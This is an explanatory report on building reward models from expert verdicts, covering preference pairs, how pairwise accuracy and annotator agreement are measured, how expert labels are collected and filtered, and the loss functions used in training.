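# Reward models trained on expert judgement: training, annotator disagreement and transfer between domains

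## What is a reward model, and how is its accuracy measured?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that learns from human judgements to score outputs or to pick the better of two. The outputs are usually texts from a language model, but people can write them too. Developers use reward models to steer chatbots towards answers that people find helpful. Reward models for expert judgement apply the same method to questions that require expertise, such as which research idea is more promising, which piece of writing is better, or whether a reply to a patient is safe.

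Some outputs can be checked without a reward model. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, run tests on a piece of code, or pass a proof to a formal checker. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, point out that training on such checks is hard to extend to open-ended work such as judging and proposing research ideas, which has no correct answer to check against. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training language models, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can prefer one even though neither is correct. An expert can likewise prefer one research proposal to another, but experts are few and their time is expensive, and training a language model can require thousands of verdicts on texts that have not been written yet. A reward model can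 learn from a limited number of expert verdicts and then judge those new texts.

A reward model built for general use does not fill this role well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other general skills. The best of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1 out of 100 on a test where guessing scores about 25. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) then gave the same model pairs of research ideas taken from conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected. It scored the accepted idea higher in 50.4% of pairs, which is about chance. A model that Xin and colleagues trained on research ideas reached 67.8%, though an ordinary language model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 62.8% without special training, using only a prompt asking it to review the ideas.

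### From an expert's verdict to a score

Suppose a microbiologist reads two proposals for finding out why some bacteria survive an antibiotic that kills their neighbours. Proposal A would sequence the survivors' genomes, and Proposal B would film single cells before and during treatment. Both follow the template of Xin and colleagues, which has a title, a research question, the motivations, the methods and an experiment plan. The microbiologist expects B to be more informative and marks it as the better proposal.

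That verdict becomes a preference pair, which consists of two outputs for the same task and a label showing which one the annotator judged better. An annotator is anyone who supplies judgements for training or testing, whether an expert or a crowd worker. Researchers call B the chosen output and A the rejected one. The record omits the microbiologist's reasons and the strength of the preference unless the people collecting the data ask for them.

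Pairs are popular because, as Tong and colleagues argue, comparing two ideas is easier and more reliable than scoring one idea alone, since there is no universal scale for scoring. Pairs can also be made from scores. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had scientists rate hypotheses from 1 to 9, then paired only hypotheses rated by the same scientist, so a generous rater's 7 was never compared with a severe rater's 5.

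A reward model usually starts as a language model, a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word. The network converts any text into a long list of numbers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe the common design, in which a final layer multiplies each of those numbers by a weight and adds up the results to give one score for the whole text. Training adjusts the weights, and the network beneath them, so that B scores above A and the chosen output scores above the rejected one in as many other pairs as possible. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one output is preferred. Some reward models, called generative judges, write out a verdict, often after a passage of reasoning, instead of returning only a number.

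After training, the model can score proposals that nobody has judged. If it gives proposal C a score of 1.9 and proposal D a score of 0.7, it predicts that the microbiologist would prefer C. The scores have no unit, and a score of 1.9 alone does not show whether C deserves funding.

A developer can use the scores to choose the best of several outputs, as Xin and colleagues did when they generated seven ideas for each of 60 topics and kept the highest-scoring one. The scores can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a second model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used this method to fit an idea generator to the taste of individual researchers.

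### Pairwise accuracy

Researchers test a reward model on preference pairs held back from training. Its pairwise accuracy is the share of these pairs in which it gives the higher score to the output labelled better. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

Measuring accuracy requires a rule for ties, when a model gives both items in a pair the same score. Razin and colleagues and Xin and colleagues give half a point for a tie, while Gu and colleagues count it as an error. If a model orders 130 of 200 test pairs correctly, ties on 10 and gets 60 wrong, its accuracy is (130 + 5) / 200, or 67.5%, under the first rule and 65% under the second. The choice matters most for judges that repeatedly give the same few ratings, because their scores tie often. Bao and colleagues found this pattern in general language models, which placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the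 scale.

The order of presentation can also sway judges that see both outputs at once. Tong and colleagues therefore count a verdict as correct only if the judge picks the right paper in both orders. Under this rule, a judge that always picks the first paper scores zero, and one that guesses at random each time scores 25% rather than 50%. One small model in their study, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% after it.

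An accuracy score is more reliable when it is measured on more test pairs. A model that guesses at random will score between 40% and 60% on 100 independent pairs about 95% of the time. On the 1,580 pairs used by Xin and colleagues, each with one accepted and one rejected item, that range narrows to roughly 47.5% to 52.5%.

The choice of pairs also affects measured accuracy. Xin and colleagues paired an accepted submission with a rejected one only if their average review scores differed by at least half a point, which removes the closest calls and makes the test easier than one with randomly drawn pairs. For their citation test, they matched papers on closely similar subjects, which makes the test harder. The most accurate judge that Tong and colleagues trained picked the more cited paper in 82.7% of pairs on their own test. A judge from the same project scored 60.6% on the citation pairs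 of Xin and colleagues, which came from newer papers and showed each paper's idea instead of its abstract. Accuracy depends on both the model and the test, so figures from different tests are not directly comparable.

### Agreement between experts

Accuracy measures how often a reward model's choice matches an expert's label. But a second microbiologist might have preferred proposal A, and a model that also chose A would be marked wrong. To judge an accuracy figure, we therefore need to know how often experts agree with each other.

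The agreement rate is the probability that two annotators give the same verdict on the same item. Imagine that two experts each judge the same 100 pairs of proposals, with these results:

| | Expert 2 prefers the first proposal | Expert 2 prefers the second proposal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 prefers the first proposal | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Expert 1 prefers the second proposal | 15 | 35 | 50 |
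| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 35 + 35 = 70 pairs, so the agreement rate is 70%. Two people tossing coins would have agreed on about half, however, and kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each expert preferred the first proposal half the time. If their verdicts were independent, both would prefer the first in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of cases and both would prefer the second in another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.50. Observed agreement is 0.70, which gives a kappa of (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement.

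If at least one of the two experts splits their labels evenly between two options, chance agreement is one half and kappa = (p − ½) / ½ = 2p − 1, where p is the agreement rate. Preference pairs easily meet this condition, because the order of the two proposals is arbitrary and can be shuffled. This formula is useful for interpreting published agreement rates. For example, Bao and colleagues found that independent reviewers of conference papers ranked two submissions the same way 61% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of only 0.22.

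The shortcut fails, sometimes badly, when labels are unbalanced. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two veterinary examiners looked at the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit to breed. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs (88%), with 52 judged fit and one unfit, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that the 53 agreements split into 27 fit and 26 unfit, kappa rose to 0.77 with the agreement rate unchanged. Safety labels for clinical replies can be similarly unbalanced. If two doctors each called 95% of replies safe at random, they would agree on about 90% of them.

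Statisticians differ over what to do about this. Silveira and Siqueira (2022), in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, compared agreement measures on more than a million possible two-by-two tables and concluded that kappa is unreliable when a table is unbalanced. One of the two measures they prefer is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of items, which always equals 2p − 1. Kowalska and colleagues would report that figure alongside kappa rather than replace kappa with it. Their own data support keeping kappa. Of the eight dogs that at least one examiner rejected, both examiners rejected only one, and the low kappa reflects this poor agreement while the figure of 0.77 hides it. When preference pairs are evenly split, the two measures are equal, so the choice between them doesn't matter.

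Graded scores, such as ratings from 1 to 9, need other measures because 7 and 8 are closer than 2 and 8. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from raters or error. Values near 1 mean that raters separate the items in much the same way. One common reading treats values below 0.5 as poor and above 0.9 as excellent, but *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* also gives different bands and warns that there is no standard acceptable level. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. As with kappa, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. *Agreement Between Novice Visual Assessment and Classifications Derived from Markerless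 Motion Capture* cites 0.67 as the usual minimum for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for reliable ones.

### What a test label stands for

The label "B is better than A" can mean that one expert thought so, that most experts would think so, or that B later turned out better by some measure. A model can predict one of these accurately and another poorly.

Gu and colleagues collected ratings of 2,000 research ideas from each of two PhD students and three language models, and trained a separate reward model on each rater's ratings. The reward model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings ordered 91.7% of test pairs as Haiku did, but only 54.4% as the first PhD student did. Each figure measures agreement with a particular rater, not whether the ideas were good.

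The view most experts would take is harder to observe, since nobody can poll a whole field about every pair. Researchers approximate it by pooling several people's opinions, for example with a majority label, which is the verdict most annotators gave. Xin and colleagues had two experts judge 100 pairs independently, then settle their differences by discussion. Their conference pairs also reflect pooled opinion, because the decision to accept a paper draws on several reviews. But two or three people are a small sample of a field, and another panel might have decided differently.

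Preference labels can also come from a later outcome, such as citations, which requires no panel. Tong and colleagues built 720,341 preference pairs by matching papers by field and date and labelling the more cited one as better. These labels don't depend on any one annotator's opinion, but they turn the task into forecasting. They also describe the finished paper rather than the proposal behind it, and good execution can earn citations for a modest idea. To measure this gap, Xin and colleagues had people judge the ideas themselves on 200 test items labelled from reviews or citations, and their top choice matched the label 84.5% of the time. A judge trained on citations scored 60.6% on Xin and colleagues' citation pairs but 51.6% on their review pairs, so skill at predicting citations did not carry over to predicting reviewers' judgements.

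The rest of this report covers how developers train reward models on expert verdicts, how far disagreement between experts limits them, and whether a model that judges well in one domain also does so in another. Disagreement sets an accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could score against a given set of labels. However, the biology model of Bao and colleagues matched scientists' own novelty judgements on 69% of pairs, above the 61% agreement the team had measured between conference reviewers on a different set of papers.

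## How are large sets of expert judgements collected?

A microbiologist who thinks Proposal B is better than Proposal A can record that view by choosing B, rating both proposals, marking each one against a list of criteria, or rewriting A to improve it. Researchers can also look up which proposal won funding instead of asking the microbiologist. These methods differ in cost and in what information they lose.

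### Comparisons and ratings

A direct comparison between two outputs is easy to explain and immediately produces a preference pair, but it doesn't record the annotator's reasons or the strength of the preference. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024) also objects that the outputs may differ in so many ways that the choice is hard to interpret, and that an annotator who dislikes both still has to pick one.

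Developers must also decide whether to allow ties. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a dataset in which two people with graduate degrees in the relevant field and two crowd workers judged each pair. About 26% of the verdicts were ties, which the researchers ignored in training and testing. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) removed the tie option so that annotators would look harder for small differences, though annotators could still reject both responses as invalid. Even so, the annotators' answers averaged roughly zero on 22% of items, indicating no clear overall preference.

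Ratings give more information than a choice between two responses, but they can miss small differences. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference first rated each response in a pair from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They still preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues also made preference pairs from the ratings alone, but reward models trained on these pairs were weaker.

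People also use scales differently. One of the professional writers hired by Chakrabarty and colleagues gave AI-written paragraphs a median score of 7 out of 10 and another gave them 2, so the researchers rescaled each writer's scores before comparing them. Ratings of how strongly annotators prefer one response to another have the same problem. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a later Nvidia dataset, annotators from one contractor usually called a response "better", while those from another tended towards no preference. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) suggest that the contractors may have trained people differently, or that the second group had easier questions.

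Comparisons also need careful assembly. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, had three experts judge 250 pairs of items such as posters, book covers and logos. The better item was in first place in 95.6% of pairs, so a program that always chose the first item would have scored 95.6%. Another program could score 91.2% by looking for a telltale word in the filenames. Researchers who check for these faults can fix them by shuffling the order and cleaning the filenames.

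### Rubrics

A rubric is a fixed list of criteria that annotators apply to every output. Using one makes judgements easier to explain and compare, but annotation takes longer. Under the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, annotators rate each response on five qualities and justify the helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words before comparing the two responses.

A rubric also defines in advance what counts as good. Wang and colleagues told annotators of computer code to consider its comments and style as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on those verdicts scored just 54.8% on the coding pairs of JudgeBench, a test in which only correctness matters. The same model scored 94.0%, higher than any other they tested, on pairs in which the better answer also had the advantage in length or formatting. The researchers think their instructions explain both results. If so, the annotators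 followed the rubric, and the model learned to reward qualities that JudgeBench does not measure.

### Edits

An expert can also improve a text instead of judging it. Chakrabarty and colleagues built the LAMP corpus ("Language model Authored, Manually Polished") this way. They took paragraphs from publications such as *The New Yorker*, had a language model turn each into a writing instruction, and gave the instructions to three language models. Eighteen writers with formal training in creative writing then revised the models' responses. For each change, a writer marked a passage, rewrote or deleted it, and chose one of seven reasons, such as cliché or purple prose. In a description of the sky, for example, one writer changed "seemed to hover" to "hovered".

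The first version of LAMP had 1,057 paragraphs and 8,035 edits. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) describes a version with 1,282 pairs of paragraphs and uses them to train reward models for writing. The revision counts as the preferred output in every pair.

The writers earned $100 for editing 25 paragraphs, which usually took about three hours, so each pair of original and edited paragraphs cost $4 and took about seven minutes. In the 2025 study, writers earned $100 for ranking ten sets of three texts. Each ranking contains three pairs, so a pair cost about $3.33 per writer. Editing therefore cost slightly more per pair than ranking, but it also recorded where the weaker text went wrong.

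The drawback is that most revisions were judged only by the writer who made them, who scored the paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. To get independent opinions on a sample, Chakrabarty and colleagues showed 12 of the writers three unlabelled versions of a paragraph: the original, another writer's revision, and a language model's automatic revision. The writer's revision came first in 65% of 600 rankings, with an average rank of 1.5. These figures imply that it came last in about 15% of rankings, so the original beat it in between 15% and 35%. The label in a LAMP pair would therefore wrongly predict another professional's choice at about that rate.

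Editors also differ in what they change and how much. When three writers revised the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 edits on average and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. The overlap between the passages they marked was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.23 when a match also required the same reason for the edit. Because a revision keeps most of the original, LAMP can teach a model about phrasing and detail, but much less about choosing between two entirely different stories.

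### Records of past decisions

Labels taken from existing records need no new annotation. The citation and conference pairs described earlier are examples, and other researchers use the standing of the journal that published a paper. Chakrabarty and colleagues used a similar method to extend their training data for writing. They scored 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors at 10, and 80 paragraphs that creative writing students had published in prestigious magazines at 7.5.

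Labels from editors, reviewers and prize juries are cheap because these experts have already read and judged the work for their own purposes. A program can extract hundreds of thousands of pairs from a database for little more than the cost of computing.

But past decisions depend on more than quality. A paper in a famous journal gets more readers, and so more chances to be cited, than it would elsewhere. Authors with many collaborators and former students have more people who know their work and may cite it. Editors also reject good papers that do not suit their journal. Matching papers by field and date removes some differences, but not the effects of reputation, venue and personal networks. The writing scores have the same weakness, since a paragraph by a prize-winner gets a 10 even if it is dull.

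A reward model can learn these influences along with quality. Even without access to authors' names, it may learn to favour the topics and style of well-connected groups. Wu and colleagues excluded a related kind of record, likes and clicks, from their test labels because something can be popular without being well made.

### Specialists in large general datasets

Most large preference datasets cover everyday chatbot use, where only some questions need an expert. For HelpSteer2-Preference, the contractor Scale AI sent each item to three to five annotators. HelpSteer3-Preference used the same number per item and added groups of specialists. Its more than 6,400 annotators came from 77 countries and regions, and they could search the web but not use language models. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the first three groups below, and a company called Translated supplied the fourth.

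| Part of HelpSteer3-Preference | Items | Extra requirement for annotators | Weighted kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None | 0.896 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 4,918 | Degree in a relevant subject | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 0.857 |

Weighted kappa is a version of kappa for graded answers. It gives far more weight to a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" than to one between "slightly better" and "slightly worse".

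The researchers filtered both datasets in the same way. They gave each verdict a number, from −3 if the first response was much better to 3 if the second was. For each item, they kept only the three verdicts closest to each other. If those three spanned more than two points, they dropped the item. For example, verdicts of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they would drop that item. For the remaining items, they averaged the three verdicts and rounded to the nearest whole number. They did not train on items that rounded to zero.

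In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement between annotators (weighted kappa) was 0.489 before filtering. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers discarded the outlying verdicts and the most disputed items, and to 0.878 after they also removed the items that rounded to zero. The filtering removed about 30% of the items and left 7,118 pairs.

None of this made the annotators agree more. The two experts described earlier agreed on 70 of 100 pairs of proposals, with a kappa of 0.40. If we delete the 30 pairs they disagreed on, they agree on all the rest and kappa rises to 1. But neither expert has changed their mind, so we should still expect them to disagree on about 30 of the next 100 pairs.

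Discarding outlying verdicts within an item can raise measured agreement even more. Suppose five people choose between two responses by tossing coins. At least three of them must make the same choice, so if we keep only the three most similar verdicts, agreement will be perfect on every item, even though nobody read the responses. The effect is weaker on a six-point scale, and the unfiltered agreement of 0.489 shows that the annotators shared some real judgement. Still, the annotators' agreement was 0.489, and the figure of 0.878 applies only to the items and verdicts kept after filtering.

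The same caution applies to the table. Wang and colleagues credit the high agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. But they measured agreement after filtering, so we can't tell from the figure how much each of the three contributed, or whether specialists agree more than other annotators. The scores for the science and code groups are almost identical to the score for the general group.

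Filtering can still be sensible for training, because a pair with an uncertain label may teach the model the wrong preference. It's more misleading in a test set, because it removes the hardest cases. Without them, the test may be too easy to show which model has the best judgement. In the pilot by Wu and colleagues, for example, all three experts agreed on every pair about books, brands and technology, and all five AI models tested scored 100% on those pairs.

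### Stretching human labels with AI

Even 40,000 items is small compared with the largest preference datasets, whose labels come mostly from language models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million, in a two-stage process.

In the first stage, a language model described each pair, noting the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain. Human annotators then checked a small set of pairs under a detailed protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers call these human-checked labels "gold" and labels from language models "silver".

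They then repeated the following steps eight times:

1. They trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold pairs.
2. They looked for unchecked pairs similar to the gold pairs that the model found difficult. A gold pair that the model got wrong brought in up to eight new pairs. One that it got right with 60% confidence brought in up to four, and one with 95% confidence brought in one.
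3. They showed several language models each new pair, along with similar gold pairs as examples, and combined the models' repeated verdicts into a silver label. Any new human labels joined the gold set.

The first stage produced about one million pairs. The second stage involved no people. It used the best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-checked pairs to go through the remaining tens of millions. If the best model was confident in a pair's existing label, the pair was kept without further checks. Language models did any labelling still needed.

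Human verdicts therefore had a large but mostly indirect influence on the dataset. In the first stage, they were used to test the reward model and guide the language models, while the silver labels were used for training.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, used no human verdicts on model answers. They started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a reference answer and a supporting passage from a legal handbook. They paired each question with six sets of passages, three of which lacked the evidence needed to answer it. Four language models answered each question with each set of passages, giving 2,400 candidate responses.

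Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, used a rubric to label whether each of these responses attempted an answer and, if so, whether the answer was faithful to the passages, correct and complete. A fixed rule turned the labels into preferences. If the passages contained the answer, the rule compared two responses on those four criteria in order, and the first difference decided the winner. If the passages did not contain the answer, a response that declined to answer beat one that tried. Of 3,600 possible comparisons, 1,220 produced a winner and the rest were ties.

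Franzone and colleagues checked the labels by repeating the process with three other language models, which preserved the direction of 91.7% of the preferences and reversed 1.2%. This agreement is strong, but models can share the same mistakes, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not replace a check by lawyers.

Training on the legal pairs alone raised Ministral-8B's accuracy on the legal test only from 59.3% to 61.9%, while training on general pairs about the use of sources raised it to 67.6%. The researchers attribute the small gain to differences in length, since a justified refusal is usually much shorter than an unsupported answer. When they rewrote refusals and poor answers to even out the lengths, accuracy rose to 81.8%, and adding the general pairs raised it to 84.9%.

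Since GPT-OSS-120B also labelled the test pairs, these scores mainly show that one model can learn to apply a rubric the way another does. Tests on American law are more informative because their answers didn't come from GPT-OSS-120B. Ministral-8B's score rose from 54.2% to 70.4% on questions about housing statutes, but only from 56.4% to 60.7% on bar exam questions, a change well within the margin of error. Two other models gained less than three percentage points on either test.

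The labels in the legal dataset are only partly expert judgement. Experts decided the right answers, but the researchers decided how to rank different kinds of failure, and they used a language model to identify which responses had failed. This is reasonable when an expert's reference answer settles most of the question, but harder to defend for judging the promise of a research idea, which has no reference answer. Even the version of the Skywork model that led a general benchmark was no better than chance at telling accepted research ideas from rejected ones. The best safeguard is a test set of new verdicts from experts in the field, which the labelling models have never seen.

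AI labels are clearly cheaper than human ones. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared human and AI-generated preference data at equal cost and found that AI-generated data gave good results for a small fraction of the money, but the results soon stopped improving. Matching them on helpfulness with human data took more than ten times the budget, and human data did not match them on summarising at any budget tested. Mixing the two did not combine their strengths. Language models already judge helpfulness and summarising fairly well, however, so the comparison may be less favourable to AI in specialist fields.

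### More items or more experts per item?

Suppose a developer can pay for 3,000 expert verdicts, each with an independent 80% chance of matching what most experts would say. Labelling 3,000 pairs once each would give about 600 wrong labels. Labelling 1,000 pairs three times each and taking the majority verdict would raise accuracy to 89.6%, leaving about 104 wrong labels, but the model would have a third as many examples to learn from.

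For comparing systems, the evidence favours rating more items over rating each item more than once. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) examined how often a repeated study would rank the systems in the same order. For the same budget, rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Averaging tends to cancel out errors on single documents, but a small sample of documents may be unrepresentative.

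Training may be different, because a model can learn from wrong labels as easily as from right ones. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added errors to the labels in a standard set of handwritten digits. The more errors they added, the more it helped to relabel old examples instead of labelling new ones. Every digit has a correct label that repeated checking will eventually reveal, but when experts hold different views about a research proposal, extra verdicts may only show that opinion is divided.

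Neither study tested expert preference pairs, so the right balance for them remains uncertain. HelpSteer3-Preference relied heavily on repetition, with more than 120,000 verdicts for about 40,000 items. In LAMP, most paragraphs were each revised by one writer, and 50 were revised by three. LAMP's approach seems the better default for a small budget, provided the repeated items are a random sample. Without some repetition, a developer cannot measure how often the experts disagree.

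## How does a reward model learn from these judgements?

To turn a pretrained language model into a reward model, developers usually replace the layer that predicts the next word with a scoring head, the final layer described earlier. The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the numbers the network produces after processing the task and the whole output, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights. Before training, the weights are arbitrary, so the scores are meaningless.

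### One training step

In the earlier example, a microbiologist preferred Proposal B to Proposal A. Suppose that, partway through training, the model gives B a score of 1.2 and A a score of 0.4. The Bradley–Terry model converts the gap between the scores into a probability:

P(B beats A) = σ(gap) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

The gap is 0.8, so the probability is 0.69. The loss measures how badly the model predicted the verdict. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's choice:

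loss = −ln P(chosen beats rejected)

In this case the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the microbiologist had chosen A instead, the loss would have been −ln 0.31 = 1.17.

Each training step reduces the loss by pushing the chosen output's score up and the rejected output's score down. The strength of the push is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the expert's choice. In this example, the model gave the expert's choice, B, a probability of 0.69, so the strength is 0.31. If the expert had chosen A, the scores would have been pushed the other way with a strength of 0.69. Verdicts to which the model gave a low probability therefore change it most. A pair that the model already orders correctly with a score gap of 4 has almost no effect, because the strength is only 0.02.

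The step moves the scores by changing the weights. For example, a tiny network might represent B as (1, 0) and A as (0, 1), so weights of 1.2 and 0.4 give the scores above. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 1.231 and 0.369. The gap between the scores grows to 0.86, the probability rises to 0.70 and the loss falls to 0.35.

The same step also changes the scores of proposals that nobody has judged. If the network represents Proposal C as (0.9, 0.2), its score rises from 1.16 to 1.18, because C's numbers resemble B's more than A's. Razin and colleagues derive this rule for when only the scoring head changes. Developers usually train the whole network and take much smaller steps, each averaged over hundreds or thousands of pairs.

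Because of this rule, a model can apply what it has learned to new wording. Razin and colleagues trained small models to score a few ways of agreeing with a statement above a few ways of disagreeing, then tested them on paraphrases. Models with a scoring head ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. Models that used the language model's own word probabilities as the score ranked only about 2% correctly, because they had learned to favour particular words.

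### What disagreement does to the scores

Now suppose that 70% of experts prefer B and 30% prefer A. The average loss over all of them is:

average loss = −0.7 ln σ(gap) − 0.3 ln σ(−gap)

The average loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, falls to 0.61 at a gap of 0.85, and rises to 0.95 at a gap of 3. The minimum is at ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, where the model gives B a probability of exactly 0.7. At that point, 70% of the labels push the gap wider with a strength of 0.3 and the other 30% push it narrower with a strength of 0.7, so the pushes cancel out. The model can therefore learn how experts split as well as which proposal most of them prefer.

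A reward model doesn't need many labels for the same pair, because it can pool evidence from similar pairs. But if it trains many times on pairs with only one label each, it can memorise those labels and keep widening the gap between the two responses' scores. One precaution is to use each comparison only once, as Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did in *WorldPM* with 15 million pairs from an online forum.

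The Bradley–Terry probability rests on assumptions about why annotators disagree. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes one version, in which every output has a true score, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the output with the higher total. If the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve, the share of annotators who choose B is σ(gap).

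The same formula follows if all experts share one view but sometimes make mistakes. A gap of 0.85 could mean that 70% of experts firmly prefer B, or that each expert would choose B seven times out of ten. The loss is the same in both cases, which is one reason some researchers train models for individual annotators.

The formula also works differently in a reward model than in a tournament. Sun and colleagues contrast reward models with a public ranking of 130 chatbots, in which each chatbot took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. That is enough to estimate each chatbot's score directly. A research proposal may appear in only one comparison, so the reward model has to estimate its score from features that its text shares with other proposals.

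### Other ways to train

The Bradley–Terry loss is the most common choice, but developers have several alternatives. They differ most in how they treat a disputed item.

| Method | Loss or reward (d is B's score minus A's) | Result when 70% of experts prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | −ln σ(d) for a vote for B | A gap of 0.85 |
| Soft label | −q ln σ(d) − (1 − q) ln σ(−d), where q is the share who prefer B | A gap of 0.85 |
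| Margin | −ln σ(d − m) for a vote for B | A gap of 1.43, if every vote has a margin of m = 1 |
| Regression | (score − rating)² | Each proposal's average rating |
| Category label | −ln P(label) | A 70% probability for the label "B" |
| Generative judge with reinforcement learning | Reward of 1 for matching the label, 0 otherwise | A verdict for B every time |

**Regression** trains the scoring head to predict a rating. Squared error is lowest when the prediction is the average rating, so a proposal that half the experts rate 4 and half rate 0 gets the same score as one that everybody rates 2. The advantage is that scores are on the same scale as the ratings. HelpSteer2-Preference trained a regression model on helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, and its scores typically stayed in that range. The paper's best Bradley–Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, the forerunner of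 RewardBench 2. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the loss unchanged.

**Soft labels** replace the single winner with a probability. If seven of ten experts prefer B, q is 0.7, and the loss is exactly the average of ten separate Bradley–Terry losses. A majority label discards the size of the split. When experts split 70–30 in favour of B, the majority of a panel of three would favour B about 78% of the time, so a model trained on majority labels would learn a reward gap of 1.29 and overstate how much individual experts agree.

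Soft labels can also come from graded answers. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. A tie sets q to 0.5, which pulls the two scores together. The approach relies on annotators' estimates being right on average, which is a strong assumption for experts who rarely see how their colleagues vote.

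**Margins** require a wider gap between the two scores when the expert's preference is stronger. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, adding a margin of 2 raises the loss from 0.37 to 1.46 and the push from 0.31 to 0.77. However, the gap then no longer corresponds to the share of experts on each side. With a margin of 1 on every vote, a 70–30 split produces a gap of 1.43, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to 81% rather than 70%.

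Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". This has the same effect as repeating the strong preferences in the training data. It also gives more influence to a minority with strong preferences. If seven experts find B slightly better and three find A much better, B has a total weight of 7 and A has 9, so the model learns to prefer A.

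On RewardBench, this scaled loss scored 92.7, while the ordinary and margin versions both scored 91.5. Regression on helpfulness scored 93.0. Training with regression first and the scaled loss second raised the score to 93.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that using all the information annotators give matters more than the choice between ratings and comparisons.

None of these methods is consistently best, however. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained three language models on each of two datasets and found that margins, scaled losses and soft labels each beat the other two in some cases. They object that developers choose the margins and probabilities by intuition. Their own method uses the data to learn cut-off points for how wide a score gap counts as "slightly better" or "much better". One version of it had the best average in seven of twelve comparisons.

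**Category labels** suit judgements about single items, such as whether a reply to a patient is safe, borderline or unsafe. The model gives each category a probability, and the loss is lowest when the probabilities match the shares of experts who chose each category. If the developer keeps only the most likely category, they lose this information about how the experts' judgements were divided.

Preference pairs can also be used to train an ordinary classifier. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) label every chosen output a winner and every rejected one a loser, then train the classifier to recognise winners by judging each output on its own. A good proposal that lost to an excellent one is labelled a loser, but the classifier does not have to fit a precise difference in score for every pair.

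**Generative judges** can learn by reinforcement learning. For each pair, the judge writes several passages of reasoning, each ending in a verdict. A passage gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the expert's label and 0 otherwise. Training then makes passages with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If five of eight verdicts match the label, for example, those five passages become more likely and the other three less likely. If all eight match, or none do, the rewards are equal and the pair provides no training signal.

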